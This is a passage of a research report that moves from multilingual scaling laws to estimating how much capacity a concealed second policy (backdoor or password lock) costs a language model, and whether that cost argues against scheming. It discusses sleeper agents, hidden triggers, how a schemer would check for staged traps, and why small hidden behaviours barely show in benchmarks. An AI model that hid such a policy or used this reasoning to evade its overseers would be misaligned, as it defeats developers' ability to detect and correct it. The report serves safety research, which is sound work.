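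Longpre and colleagues found that φ is 0.11 and ψ is −0.04. Doubling the number of languages therefore multiplies the size term by 2^0.11, or 1.08, and the data term by 2^−0.04, or 0.97.

To keep the size term unchanged when the languages double, the model must grow from N to N′ parameters, where

(2K)^φ / N′^α = K^φ / N^α, so N′/N = 2^(φ/α)

Longpre and colleagues don't print α for this fit, but it can be calculated from their finding that four times as many languages require a model 1.4 times as large. This makes φ/α about 0.243 and α about 0.45, so doubling the number of languages requires a model 2^0.243, or 1.18, times as large. Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) give the same 1.18 in a later summary, also titled *ATLAS*. The agreement confirms the arithmetic but doesn't independently test the law, since both figures come from the same fit. A separate fit to models trained only on English has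 a size exponent of 0.41, which would give 1.20.

Doubling the number of languages also requires 1.66 times as much text in total, which is 17% less per language. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows by a factor of 1.18 × 1.66, or 1.96. Training one model on all the languages therefore takes almost as much compute as training two models on half of them each. The joint model saves parameters, because it has only 1.18 times as many as one of the two smaller models, which together have twice as many. By the same formula, a model of 50 languages needs about 2.6 times the parameters of a model of one language to match its loss.

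The percentage increase in parameters needed to add one language falls quickly, from 18% for the second language to about 0.5% for the 51st.

### Less room or less text

A model that learns twice as many languages from the same total amount of text gets half as much text in each, so its loss on each may rise even if it has ample capacity. The law can separate the effect of having less text from the effect of limited capacity, because D is the amount of text in one language only.

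Suppose the original model has the best balance of size and text for its compute. Longpre and colleagues show that the size term then makes up a share β/(α + β) of the loss above L∞. Their figures imply that β is about 0.15, so the size term's share is about 24% and the data term's is 76%. If the languages double and each keeps its full amount of text, the new loss above L∞, relative to the old, is

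0.24 × 1.08 + 0.76 × 0.97 = 1.00

If each language keeps all its text, the help from other languages almost exactly offsets the lost capacity. If the total amount of text stays the same instead, the loss above L∞ rises by nearly 8%, and three quarters of that rise comes from the data term. For a model with this balance of size and data terms, the curse of multilinguality would be mostly a shortage of text. The offset is this close partly by chance, because the exponents are rounded. For a small model trained on a great deal of text, the size term makes up most of the loss, so adding languages should hurt even if each keeps all its text.

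A model trained for a fixed number of steps also goes through each language's text fewer times when it has more languages to learn.

Vocabulary is another limit. A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed list, which held 64,000 entries in *ATLAS*. When many languages share the list, each gets fewer whole words, and its other words are split into pieces. Longpre and colleagues found that even models trained on only one language needed more compute to reach the same loss when their vocabulary was built for many, especially in English.

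*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) compared existing monolingual and multilingual models on telling apart the senses of ambiguous words in English and Spanish, and found that the multilingual models did worse. They also split more words into several tokens, spread their internal representations less evenly over the available directions and, in Spanish, did worse on a measure of attention. Together, these differences statistically accounted for the gap in performance, but a correlation among existing models does not establish which of them caused it.

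The quality of the text may also matter. According to *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment*, Foroutan and colleagues argued in 2025 that limited capacity makes a model more vulnerable to the noisy text common in languages with few resources, and that the number of languages is not itself the problem.

### Twelve languages in a very small model

Lexical normalization rewrites the abbreviations and misspellings of online text in standard form, such as "tmrw" as "tomorrow". Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a model of 1.49 million parameters for this task, varying the number of datasets from one to twelve. Ten of the datasets covered one language each, and two covered text that mixes languages. The 390 runs used random combinations of languages and three random seeds.

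The measure is the error reduction rate:

(accuracy − accuracy of copying) / (1 − accuracy of copying)

Copying means leaving every word as it is, which is usually right because most words are already standard. A rate of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than copying, and a negative rate means the model introduces more errors than it corrects.

The rate averaged 0.312 over ten languages when each was trained alone and 0.316 with two languages. It then fell to 0.191 with all twelve, about 40% below the peak. Accuracy fell much less, although Rahbar's summary describes the drop in the rate as a drop in accuracy. In English, the rate fell from 0.384 alone to 0.088 with all twelve, but only 7.6% of the words in the training text needed changing. If the test text was similar, English accuracy fell from about 95.3% to 93.1%.

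Each language kept all its own text in these runs, so having less text can't explain the decline, but fewer passes through that text might. Training ran for at most 8,000 steps of 256 tokens, or about 2 million tokens. That allows up to 58 passes through the English text alone, but only seven through all twelve datasets together. The actual difference could be smaller, because many runs may have stopped early, when performance on held-out text no longer improved. Rahbar acknowledges that the design does not separate the effects of limited capacity, reduced exposure and interference.

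A second version capped the total amount of training text, and the rate fell by 52%. Rahbar takes this as a sign that languages compete for space in the model. The cap rules out a larger pool of text as the cause of the decline, but it also leaves less text for each language, which would also tend to steepen the fall. The version with full data for every language is better evidence of crowding.

Rahbar left Spanish and Italian out of the average because the model scored below zero on both at every number of languages. Unlike the other ten, these two scored higher when the model learned all twelve languages than when it learned each alone. They also had the fewest examples of words that need changing, roughly 550 and 920, so training on other languages probably helped them more than sharing the model hurt them. Including them changes the average decline only from 40% to 45%.

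### Equal text and exposure for every language

A stricter test uses models with no vocabulary. Pixel language models read text as images of the written words, so languages don't have to share a limited list of tokens. Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, trained models with 86 million parameters on 4, 8 and 16 languages. Each language had the same amount of text, and every model went through its training text about 4.3 times. The number of training steps was fixed, so they doubled or quadrupled the amount of text used at each step and raised the learning rate to match.

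They then tested English, Hindi, Ukrainian and Chinese, the four languages all the models shared. Performance on these was slightly lower with 16 languages than with 4 on all five sets of tests. Smaller data shares, fewer passes and vocabulary limits can't explain the decline, so competition for capacity is the most likely cause. The larger batches and higher learning rates may also have contributed.

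A model with 307 million parameters, trained on the same 16 languages, did better on all five sets than the smaller model had with 4. The extra capacity more than made up for the added languages. But Kesen and colleagues did not train a model of that size on only 4 languages, so the experiment doesn't show whether the other 12 still hurt the larger model's performance.

On a standard set of English tests, an English-only model scored 78.7 and the small 16-language model scored 73.3. Part of this 5.4-point gap may come from a difference in training data. The English-only model was trained on as much text as the four-language model, all of it in English, so its training data contained four times as much English as any multilingual model's.

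### More storage without more computation

Adding blocks, called experts, to a mixture-of-experts network increases its storage but barely changes the computation per token. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used this to test whether languages compete for storage or computation. They trained 64 configurations with 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages, four model sizes and up to 32 experts, all with the same vocabulary. To measure the effect of adding languages, they compared models trained on 12 and on 200 languages by their loss on the same 12, when both had seen the same amount of text in those 12.

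| Experts | Increase in loss from 12 to 200 languages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0796 |
| 4 | 0.0648 |
| 16 | 0.0321 |
| 32 | 0.0135 |

An increase of 0.0796 in loss lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 8%, assuming natural logarithms. Using 32 experts removed 83% of the increase. At one model size, Dag and colleagues repeated the comparison with different random seeds and got reductions of 84%, 83% and 66%. On two collections of text from other sources, the reductions were only 20% to 62%, so 83% is probably too high for text unlike the training data.

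These results suggest that the languages were limited more by storage than by computation. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a mixture-of-experts network can use most of its extra weights to store facts. But part of the benefit may come from less interference between languages. Dag and colleagues cite evidence that such networks tend to send different languages to different experts in the early and late layers, and to share experts in the middle layers.

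The timing of the penalty agrees with the *ATLAS* formula. In the largest models, training on 200 languages at first gave a lower loss on the original 12 than training on those 12 alone, but gave a higher loss as training continued. Early on, a shortage of text limits the model, and the other languages help to fill the gap. Later, the model's size becomes the limit.

Dag and colleagues' formula predicts a less stable penalty for adding languages than *ATLAS* does. It lets the value of extra parameters depend on the number of languages. This change and another that links size and data together made predictions for unseen configurations more accurate. The factor of 1.18 per doubling may therefore be an average over the tested range rather than a constant.

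An average over languages can also hide declines in individual languages. Dag and colleagues expanded a 50-language model to 200 languages and increased training compute until the mean loss on the original 50 had recovered. This took 1.92 times the compute, but 32 of the 50 languages were still worse than before. Another configuration restored all 50 at 2.32 times the compute.

The main tests differ in what they control for:

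| Test | Text per language | Training exposure | Vocabulary | Model capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | Varied, with its own term in the formula | Not separated from text | Shared list of 64,000 tokens | Eleven sizes |
| Lexical normalization | Constant in the main version | Not controlled | Single characters | One size |
| Pixel models | Constant | Constant | None | Two sizes, the larger with 16 languages only |
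| Mixture of experts | Matched | Matched | Shared list of 64,000 tokens | Four sizes, up to 32 experts |

The pixel and mixture-of-experts studies give the best evidence that languages actually compete for a model's capacity. In both, the loss in performance is modest, and adding weights either reduces it or more than makes up for it.

### How much room the representations need

Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, asked whether some of this cost is unavoidable. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a piece of text. They require concepts to have the same pattern of similarities within every language, and each word to be closer to its translations than to any word with a different meaning. They prove that the list's length needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages.

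The construction forms each embedding by joining two vectors, one for the concept and one for the language. If the two vectors have the same norm, the cosine between two embeddings is the average of their concept cosine and their language cosine. Suppose "dog" and "cat" have a concept cosine of 0.8, and English and German have a language cosine of 0.9. "Dog" and German "Hund" share a concept, so their cosine is (1 + 0.9)/2, or 0.95. "Dog" and "cat" share a language, so their cosine is (0.8 + 1)/2, or 0.90. The translation is therefore closer, as required. The language vectors must be similar to one another but still distinct, and the number of such vectors grows exponentially with their dimension. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages.

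The proof assumes that all languages express the same concepts, with the same relations between them. It also covers only the embeddings, but the weights must store the mapping from each word to its concept as well. If a language has 10,000 words whose forms are unrelated to their meanings, identifying the right concept for each takes about 13 bits. That is 130,000 bits per language, or 65,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter, and the total grows in proportion to the number of languages. Vocabulary in this narrow sense therefore takes few parameters, but grammar, idioms and local knowledge require additional ones.

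Bafna and colleagues also trained small models on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups. They varied whether the total text grew with the number of languages, whether languages had equal or realistic shares of it, and whether they tested all the languages or a fixed ten. Every measure of embedding quality got worse in four set-ups. In the other four, at least one measure stayed stable or improved, and these were generally the ones where the tested languages kept plenty of text. In one of these, the ten tested languages kept all their text as others were added, and quality stayed roughly the same. The results support the view that much of the reported curse of multilinguality is a shortage of data, at least for embedding quality.

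### Shared content keeps the cost low

Each of Guo and colleagues' shuffled image classifiers behaved like a network with 1/K of the host's capacity. At that rate, doubling the number of models would require a host twice as large, whereas doubling the number of languages requires one only 1.18 times as large. The most likely reason for the difference is that languages, unlike independent packed models, have much in common, so a model that has learned from English text how rain forms does not have to learn it again in French.

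This sharing also makes interference hard to measure. Shared features reduce the number of parameters needed as well as the amount of text, so they lower φ as well as ψ. The fitted φ of 0.11 therefore reflects competition between languages minus the parameters saved by sharing, and the fit can't show how large φ would be without sharing.

Tests on pairs of languages show that interference can be substantial despite the shared content. Longpre and colleagues compared 2-billion-parameter models trained on an equal mix of two languages with models trained on one. They scored each pair by how many tokens the bilingual model needed to match the monolingual model's loss in the target language. A score of zero means that it needed the same amount of text in that language, and a negative score means more. The average was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts.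 If these scores follow the stated definition without further scaling, the bilingual models needed about 12% and 20% more text in the target language, respectively. They measured only some of the pairs directly and estimated the rest from fine-tuning runs. They also found that interference was weaker in larger models.

They suggest that a common script helps mainly because it lets languages share tokens and other surface features. The pixel models, which have no tokens to share, partly test this. The pixel model already knew the Latin script from English, but adding four languages in that script hurt its original languages about as much as adding four in new scripts.

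Multilingual training also differs from packing in that all the languages are in the loss from the start, so gradient descent can arrange the whole network to suit them. The model can also tell from the text which language to use. When memory is plentiful, training separate models for different sets of languages can work better. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* cites work by Blevins and colleagues in which separately trained expert models, each for a subset of the languages, outperformed jointly trained ones across 16 languages.

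The *ATLAS* figures therefore estimate the extra resources a language model needs to learn a related skill when it trains on everything together. An unrelated skill would probably need more. None of these studies tests this directly, which would mean replacing the added languages with equally complex text that shares no content with the first language, then measuring how much larger the model must be to keep its original loss.

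## Estimating the cost of a concealed second policy

No published experiment measures how much a concealed second policy reduces performance on the main task. Scaling laws allow a rough estimate, because they predict how much worse a model would do with fewer weights. The loss figures below were calculated for this report from published fits, and they depend on assumptions that could be wrong.

### From a share of the weights to a rise in loss

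With a single language, the multilingual law reduces to the ordinary scaling law

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where E replaces L∞ as the symbol for the unavoidable loss. Only the middle term, the size term, depends on the number of parameters, N. Suppose a second policy takes a share s of the weights, which leaves (1 − s)N for the main one. The middle term becomes

A / ((1 − s)N)^α = (A / N^α) × (1 − s)^−α

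so it rises by the fraction (1 − s)^−α − 1.

The usual value of α is 0.34, from the Chinchilla law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022. If the second policy uses a tenth of the weights, the size term rises by 3.6% (0.9^−0.34 ≈ 1.036).

Later analyses roughly support that value of 0.34. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) refitted the law under three interpretations of the Chinchilla models' sizes, and the fitted constants barely changed. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) treated width and depth separately, with exponents of 0.87 for width and 0.97 for depth. The number of weights in a transformer, N, grows roughly as its width squared times its depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, each is proportional to the cube root of N, so the equivalent exponents for N are about 0.29 and 0.32. These are reassuringly close to 0.34, though they rely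 on data reconstructed from the same Chinchilla experiments.

Longpre and colleagues, using different data, give three scaling laws for English with widely varying exponents. One was fit to models trained only on English, one to English-only models with a multilingual vocabulary, and one to models trained on many languages.

| Fit | α | Rise in the size term, s = 1% | s = 10% | s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
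| Chinchilla | 0.34 | 0.34% | 3.6% | 26.6% |
| English only | 0.41 | 0.41% | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| English only, multilingual vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.64% | 6.9% | 54.8% |
| Multilingual training | 0.16 | 0.16% | 1.7% | 11.7% |

These are percentages of the size term, which differs between fits, so the last row can't be read as the smallest rise in loss. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the size term is 0.044 in the English-only law, 0.013 with the multilingual vocabulary and 0.55 with multilingual training. The next table shows the rise in the whole loss, assuming a trillion tokens of English text.

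| Fit | Whole loss | Rise, s = 1% | s = 10% | s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.76 | 0.024% | 0.26% | 1.9% |
| English only, multilingual vocabulary | 0.86 | 0.009% | 0.10% | 0.8% |
| Multilingual training | 0.83 | 0.107% | 1.13% | 7.8% |

The order is now reversed, and the smallest exponent gives the largest estimate. The multilingual fit puts the unavoidable loss for English at zero, so the size and data terms have to account for all of the loss. That is implausible, so this fit's estimate is probably too high. The English-only law gives a more sensible central estimate, though it could be several times too high or too low.

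In the two fits to English-only training, the whole loss rises much less than the size term, because most of the loss has other causes. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) warns against similarly confusing the whole loss with part of it in the literature on training compute, where Chinchilla's exponent looks about three times as large as others partly because it describes only the loss above the unavoidable 1.69.

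A developer could also compensate by building a larger model. Restoring the main policy to its original size takes 1/(1 − s) times as many weights, which is 1% more for a share of 1%, 11% more for a tenth and twice as many for a half. This may be the most useful measure of the overhead, since it doesn't depend on α and the exponents are disputed.

The formula assumes that the second policy takes weights of average usefulness. The network would perform better if the second policy took the least useful weights instead. Mallya and Lazebnik zeroed half the weights of VGG-16, and its error rose by less than a percentage point. Language models trained on a lot of text have fewer weights to spare, so choosing the least useful ones may help them less.

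The formula also treats model size and the amount of training text as separate causes of loss. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) finds that their effects are not fully separable. A law that includes an interaction between them fitted its measurements better, especially for extreme combinations of the two. The estimate is therefore least reliable for a small model trained on a very large amount of text, or a large model trained on very little.

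### A full model, an adapter and a switch

The share s could take almost any value, because it depends on how much the second policy reuses from the first. Three cases for a model with 7 billion parameters cover most of the range.

If the second policy is a full model, as large as the main one and sharing nothing with it, each gets half the capacity. Guo and colleagues' shuffled classifiers suggest this split, which raises the size term by 26.6% at α = 0.34, but those classifiers needed an external key. If both policies run in the same pass with separate neurons, the main one keeps only a quarter of the weights, and the size term rises by 60%. Under the English-only law, the total loss rises by 1.9% with an external key and by 4.5% when both policies run in the same pass.

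**A difference the size of a small adapter.** Here the second policy uses the main policy's knowledge and skills and stores only what it does differently. If that difference would fit in an adapter of 10 million 16-bit numbers, it would take up at most 160 million bits. Storing those bits would fill 44 million of the model's parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 80 million at 2 bits. That is 0.6% to 1.1% of the model, and it raises the size term by 0.2% to 0.4%. With the exponents of 0.16 and 0.63 instead, the increase ranges from 0.1% to 0.7%.

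Even this estimate is probably too high, because trained adapters don't use all 16 bits of each number. Tan and colleagues measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable number, so an adapter of this size would hold 20 to 34 million bits. The model would need 6 to 17 million parameters to store them, or 0.08% to 0.24% of its weights.

The adapter's size is an assumption, and researchers often use larger adapters. In *Locket*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) trained adapters that each make a language model refuse one kind of request, such as mathematics problems. Each adapter had about 120 million parameters, or 1.6 to 1.7% of the base model. At the rates that Tan and colleagues measured, an adapter of that size could hold enough information to fill 1% to 3% of a 7-billion-parameter model. Refusing mathematics problems surely takes far less information, so an adapter's size gives an upper limit, often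 a very loose one, on what the behaviour needs.

A second policy needs the least extra capacity when it requires no new skills. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) describes a toy example in which small transformers were trained to apply sequences of simple functions, chosen from a set of 32, to four numbers. When a one-token password was missing, the model had to skip 16 of the functions. It could already compute all 32, so the second policy consisted of a way to detect the password and a way to skip half the functions.

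Suppose such a switch takes 100 neurons in layers of width 4,096. Each neuron has 4,096 input weights and 4,096 output weights, so the switch uses about 820,000 weights, or 0.012% of the model. The figure of 100 neurons is a guess, but even 1,000 would use only 0.12%.

| Case | Share of weights lost to the main policy | Rise in the size term, α = 0.34 | Rise in the whole loss, English-only law |
|---|---|---|---|
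| Full second model, outside key | 50% | 26.6% | 1.9% |
| Full second model, separate neurons | 75% | 60% | 4.5% |
| Adapter-sized difference, 16 bits per number | 0.6–1.1% | 0.2–0.4% | 0.015–0.028% |
| Adapter-sized difference, measured storage | 0.08–0.24% | 0.03–0.08% | 0.002–0.006% |
| Bare switch of 100 neurons | 0.012% | 0.004% | 0.0003% |

A full second model needs more than a thousand times as much capacity as a bare switch, and no plausible error in α would change the estimate by nearly that much. The estimate therefore depends far more on how much the second policy shares with the first than on the exact scaling law.

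### Costs that the share leaves out

The table counts the weights that hold the concealed policy but leaves out the switch that activates it. A fixed password is easy to recognise, but working out from context whether anyone is watching is much harder. A capable model may already compute much of what this requires, such as who is speaking and what kind of task it faces, and the switch would then only have to read those features.

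Even a simple switch needs training to make it precise. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform well only with a password, they put a wrong password in 80% of the prompts that called for poor answers and no password in the other 20%. The model therefore had to learn the specific password instead of reacting to any unusual text. The separation got worse when each subject had its own password. Models then did better than intended without the password and worse than intended with it, especially when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as difficulty levels in mathematics.

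Errors in the switch can raise the main-task loss more than diverting weights from the main task does. Training on the main task penalises false activations, in which the second policy acts on an ordinary input, but not missed cues. If the switch fires falsely on a fraction f of inputs and the loss on those inputs doubles, the average loss rises by a fraction f. For the adapter-sized difference, diverting the weights raised the loss by at most 0.028%, and one misfire in 3,600 inputs would raise it just as much. For the bare switch, one misfire in 300,000 inputs would raise the loss more than diverting the weights does.

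A second policy may also need computation on every input, even when it is idle. That computation occupies neurons within a single pass. Giving up 1% of the width removes about 2% of the weights in each layer. With the width exponent of 0.87, losing that 1% raises the width-dependent part of the loss by 0.9%.

If the model works out in writing whether to switch, the extra computation is easier to see. Twenty extra tokens before a 500-token answer add about 4% to the computation needed to produce it. That is several times the adapter's share of the weights, and it recurs with every answer. Switching based on a simple feature inside the network avoids this extra computation but is less reliable in unfamiliar situations.

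### Capability scores of models trained to switch

Researchers have trained many language models to behave one way normally and another way on cue. Comparing the models' general ability before and after this training could test the estimate, but few papers report the comparison.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reviewed eleven earlier papers on model organisms, which are models fine-tuned to show a chosen behaviour so that others can study it. Only four reported a score for general knowledge, including the 2024 sleeper-agent paper by Hubinger and colleagues, whose models changed their behaviour when a trigger appeared. None fully measured the quality of ordinary conversation, though four did so in part. The 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues on auditing a model with a hidden objective and *AuditBench*, a 2026 collection of models with planted behaviours,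 reported only how reliably their models showed the planted behaviour.

Greenblatt and colleagues likewise compare accuracy on the locked tasks with and without the password. They don't compare general ability before and after locking.

He and colleagues provide that comparison. They locked skills in DeepSeek-7B-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, by fine-tuning all its weights so that it refused certain requests unless the prompt contained a password. They then tested the locked model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, which they had left unlocked.

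| Locked skills | MMLU, password-locked by full fine-tuning | MMLU, locked with adapters on a frozen base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics and database queries | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics, database queries and summarising | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Full fine-tuning lowered the model's MMLU score substantially, from 0.53 to 0.46, but learning when to refuse three kinds of request can't use up much of a model with 7 billion parameters. Adapters taught the model to refuse the same requests and left its score unchanged. The adapters had their own weights, so they took none from the base model, but the more important difference is that the base stayed frozen. He et al. attribute the decline under full fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting, which seems right.

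The summarising scores also fit forgetting better than a shortage of capacity. Locking mathematics alone lowered the score from 23 to 11. With database queries locked as well, the score was 27, higher than before any locking. If the locked behaviours were using up capacity, locking a second one should not have restored the lost ability.

Wang and colleagues found a similar effect of the training method. They examined 80 released versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, each of which applied a hidden rule to questions such as whether to buy a certain car. On MT-Bench, a test in which another language model grades conversational answers, these versions got 85.7% of the original model's score. Yet the rules were decision trees at most four questions deep, which take perhaps a few hundred bits to write down. Their training had taught the released versions to answer with a single "yes" or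 "no", which evidently damaged their conversation.

The models' MT-Bench and MMLU scores recovered significantly when Wang and colleagues retrained them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, even though the hidden rules were the same. In another collection, two models each showed the planted behaviour about 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself. The loss of ability in these models is therefore weak evidence of how much capacity the behaviour needs.

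Fingerprinting gives a cleaner test because the amount of added information is known. A fingerprint is a secret prompt with a matching response, which lets a model's owner recognise copies of it. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) added 24,576 fingerprints, each with a 16-token prompt and a one-token response, to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The model's average score on standard benchmarks fell only slightly.

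Storing the fingerprints can't have taken much of the model's capacity. A token from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so all the prompts and responses together contain at most 7.1 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, they would fill 3.6 million parameters, or 0.04% of the model. Yet earlier methods noticeably damaged models after a few hundred fingerprints.

Nasery and colleagues reduced the damage in two ways, neither of which adds capacity. They chose responses that were unusual but sensible, so that the model's predictions had to change less. They also kept the model close to its original state by averaging its weights with the original ones at every step and mixing in text the original model had written.

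*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) trained three models to leave a statistical mark in their text only when responding to prompts of a chosen kind. The only significant drop in accuracy across eight benchmarks was in programming, for the smallest model, which had about a billion parameters. A smaller model has less spare capacity, but fine-tuning also disturbs it more, and the experiment doesn't separate these possible causes of the drop. Scores fell further when training didn't penalize drift from the original model.

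These experiments are consistent with the estimate that a small conditional behaviour needs little capacity, but benchmark scores vary too much to confirm the amount. When He and colleagues attached different combinations of adapters to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, its MMLU score ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, compared with 0.67 for the model alone. A rise of a few hundredths of a percent in the loss would be too small to detect amid that variation.

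The loss is more sensitive. More frequent keyed training did not raise the loss of El Feghali and colleagues' public model, but that model shared most of its weights with the keyed one. A direct test of the estimate would be to train models from scratch with and without an unrelated second policy, on equal amounts of main-task text, and compare their losses over many random seeds.

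## Does cheap packing defeat the cost argument against scheming?

A model is scheming if it behaves well in training in order to pursue other aims later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses a narrower definition, in which the later aim is power for the model itself or for other AI systems. It puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat more capable than humans, has coherent goals, understands its own situation and was trained with ordinary methods. *How will we update about scheming?* (Greenblatt, 2025) also gives about 25%, for the first AI systems able to make top human experts obsolete.

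The cost argument is that training should favour an honest model over a schemer, because training penalises waste and a schemer needs reasoning or machinery that an honest model can do without. The packing experiments weaken this argument as it applies to storage, but they provide little evidence about computation and don't show that training would produce a schemer.

### What a schemer has to store and compute

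Carlsmith lists the extra reasoning a schemer must do. It must work out that doing well in training serves its long-term aim, and check, often and accurately enough, whether the time has come to act on that aim. If it undermines its developers in the meantime, for example by inserting backdoors into code, it must also avoid getting caught. This undermining is optional, and it usually lowers the schemer's reward because the schemer does the task less well.

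This reasoning takes computation whenever the model runs, and it also takes storage, because the weights have to encode it. Carlsmith warns that this makes the two hard to separate, but the distinction is still useful here because packing experiments mostly measure storage.

A 2022 forum post, *the speed simplicity prior is probably anti deceptive*, compares three simplified programs that have the same general knowledge and the same ability to plan.

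| Program | What else it stores | What it does during training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | How to identify the training objective | Pursues that objective |
| Deceptive, two stored goals | How to identify the training objective, a second goal, and a check for whether training is over | Runs the check, then pursues the training objective |
| Deceptive, one stored goal | The second goal and a way to connect it to the current task | Works out afresh that pursuing the training objective serves its own goal, then pursues it |

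The program with two stored goals most closely resembles a network with a concealed second policy. It is longer and slower than the honest program, though the post's author thinks only slightly. The program with one stored goal may be shorter than the honest one, but it has to repeat its reasoning in every new situation. If training favours speed strongly enough relative to brevity, it will favour the honest program over the other two.

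Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that storage favours the schemer. Any capable model needs to understand the world and to plan, so he compares only the goals. An honest model has to store what its developers want, or a reliable way to find out, and this takes more space as their wishes get more complicated. A schemer can store any simple long-term goal and work out the developers' wishes as it runs. The result is in its features, so it takes up no weights. Hubinger concludes that the schemer is not necessarily more complex but always needs more computation.

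Carlsmith doubts that the saving in storage is large. A model that already has a concept of honesty needs only a pointer to it, and he guesses that such a concept takes up at most 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter model. He then imagines a network with a thousand layers that can perform fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence. If the decision to play along takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation. He expects this to outweigh the saving in storage, though he calls the calculation hazy.

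The figure of 0.1% assumes that the network does nothing else useful during those ten steps. The networks of Havasi and colleagues processed several images at once, and a schemer's other neurons could likewise keep processing the task. Carlsmith mentions this possibility. The reasoning would then use only some of the neurons for a few steps, which could be far less than 0.1% of the computation.

### The reply from packing

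The packing results suggest a reply to the cost argument, with three premises:

1. A concealed policy costs no more than an independent packed model.
2. Packed models cost little.
3. A cost that small gives training little to select against.

If its premises hold, the reply shows that the cost argument is a poor reason to rule out scheming, not that scheming is likely.

### Cheap to store, but hard to select

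A concealed policy should need no more storage than an independent packed model, and probably much less, because a schemer can use the same knowledge and skills for both of its aims. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) observes that a few megabytes of transcripts are enough to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It also suggests that megabytes would be enough to produce a human-like schemer. Three megabytes is 24 million bits, about as much as an adapter of 10 million numbers can hold.

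Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that skills don't separate so easily from goals. They quote Beren Millidge, who argues that a network ready to pursue any goal must keep information that its current goal doesn't need, and must give up shortcuts that suit only one task. A commenter on the 2022 post made a similar complaint about its three programs, which all contain a general planner that accepts any goal. If Belrose and Pope are right, a second policy needs more skills of its own. But a policy that shares nothing with the first is an independent packed model, so their objection can raise the storage it needs only to what such a model takes.

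Packing sets no such limit on the resources needed for selection, because most packed models don't have to determine when they should run. A schemer has to determine whether to scheme each time an input might be an opportunity.

Carlsmith thinks deciding to behave well in training is probably easy, but recognising a real opportunity could be much harder if developers keep staging false ones. He compares the schemer to someone planning a crime in a state where the police constantly set traps and control much of what people can find out. A model gets caught if it checks too little for traps, but too much checking leaves less computation for its task. The model could decide once to behave well and store that decision, but it may need to repeat the check.

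Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue. The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues did learn to switch behaviour sharply, but they were trained with both right and wrong passwords, whereas a concealed policy is not trained on its real cue. Belrose and Pope also describe deep networks as collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. A reasoning model can write out a longer chain, but its developers may then be able to read it.

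Shared weights also make it harder to keep two policies apart. In a reasoning model, the same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the model to give friendly answers probably affects how it reasons. The 2025 post predicts that training a model to be friendly when it answers directly and to scheme when it reasons first takes at least 1.5 times as many examples as training it in one mode alone. It gives this prediction an 80% chance of being right but reports no test. Packing uses random keys or separate masks to avoid the problem, but a schemer that saves storage by sharing features lacks that protection.

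### Full networks can still have cheap weights

The evidence that models can be packed together with little loss of accuracy comes mainly from small image tasks in networks with excess capacity. Guo and colleagues' ten shuffled classifiers lost little accuracy because each needed only a small part of the host network's capacity. Packing would reduce accuracy more in a host network without spare capacity.

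Large language models probably have less spare capacity. Their training text contains more than they can store, and useless text and extra languages both leave less room for the rest. The fitted scaling laws also predict that every increase in size lowers the loss.

But even a full network can lose little performance when a second policy takes some of its weights. If this displaces only the least useful contents, the network might lose a few obscure facts and keep everything it uses often. Even without that advantage, loss would rise by about 0.02% under the English-only scaling law if the second policy took 1% of the weights. Zhang, Bai and colleagues also found that random masks did little harm to a fine-tuned Llama model. Giving a second policy a small share of the weights therefore seems to reduce performance only slightly, even in a language model with no unused capacity.

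But if the second policy were as large as the main one, developers would have to at least double the size of the model to make up for it.

This creates a problem for the reply from packing, which works only if a packed model takes up little of the network's capacity and a concealed policy would need no more than that. An independent policy with its own full knowledge of the world is a safe upper limit, but it takes up substantial capacity in a language model. The concealed policy could instead be a small change to the main policy, which needs little capacity but isn't an independent packed model. The main evidence that such a change needs little capacity comes from adapters and scaling laws, and packing image classifiers adds little to it.

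### How a small cost could affect training

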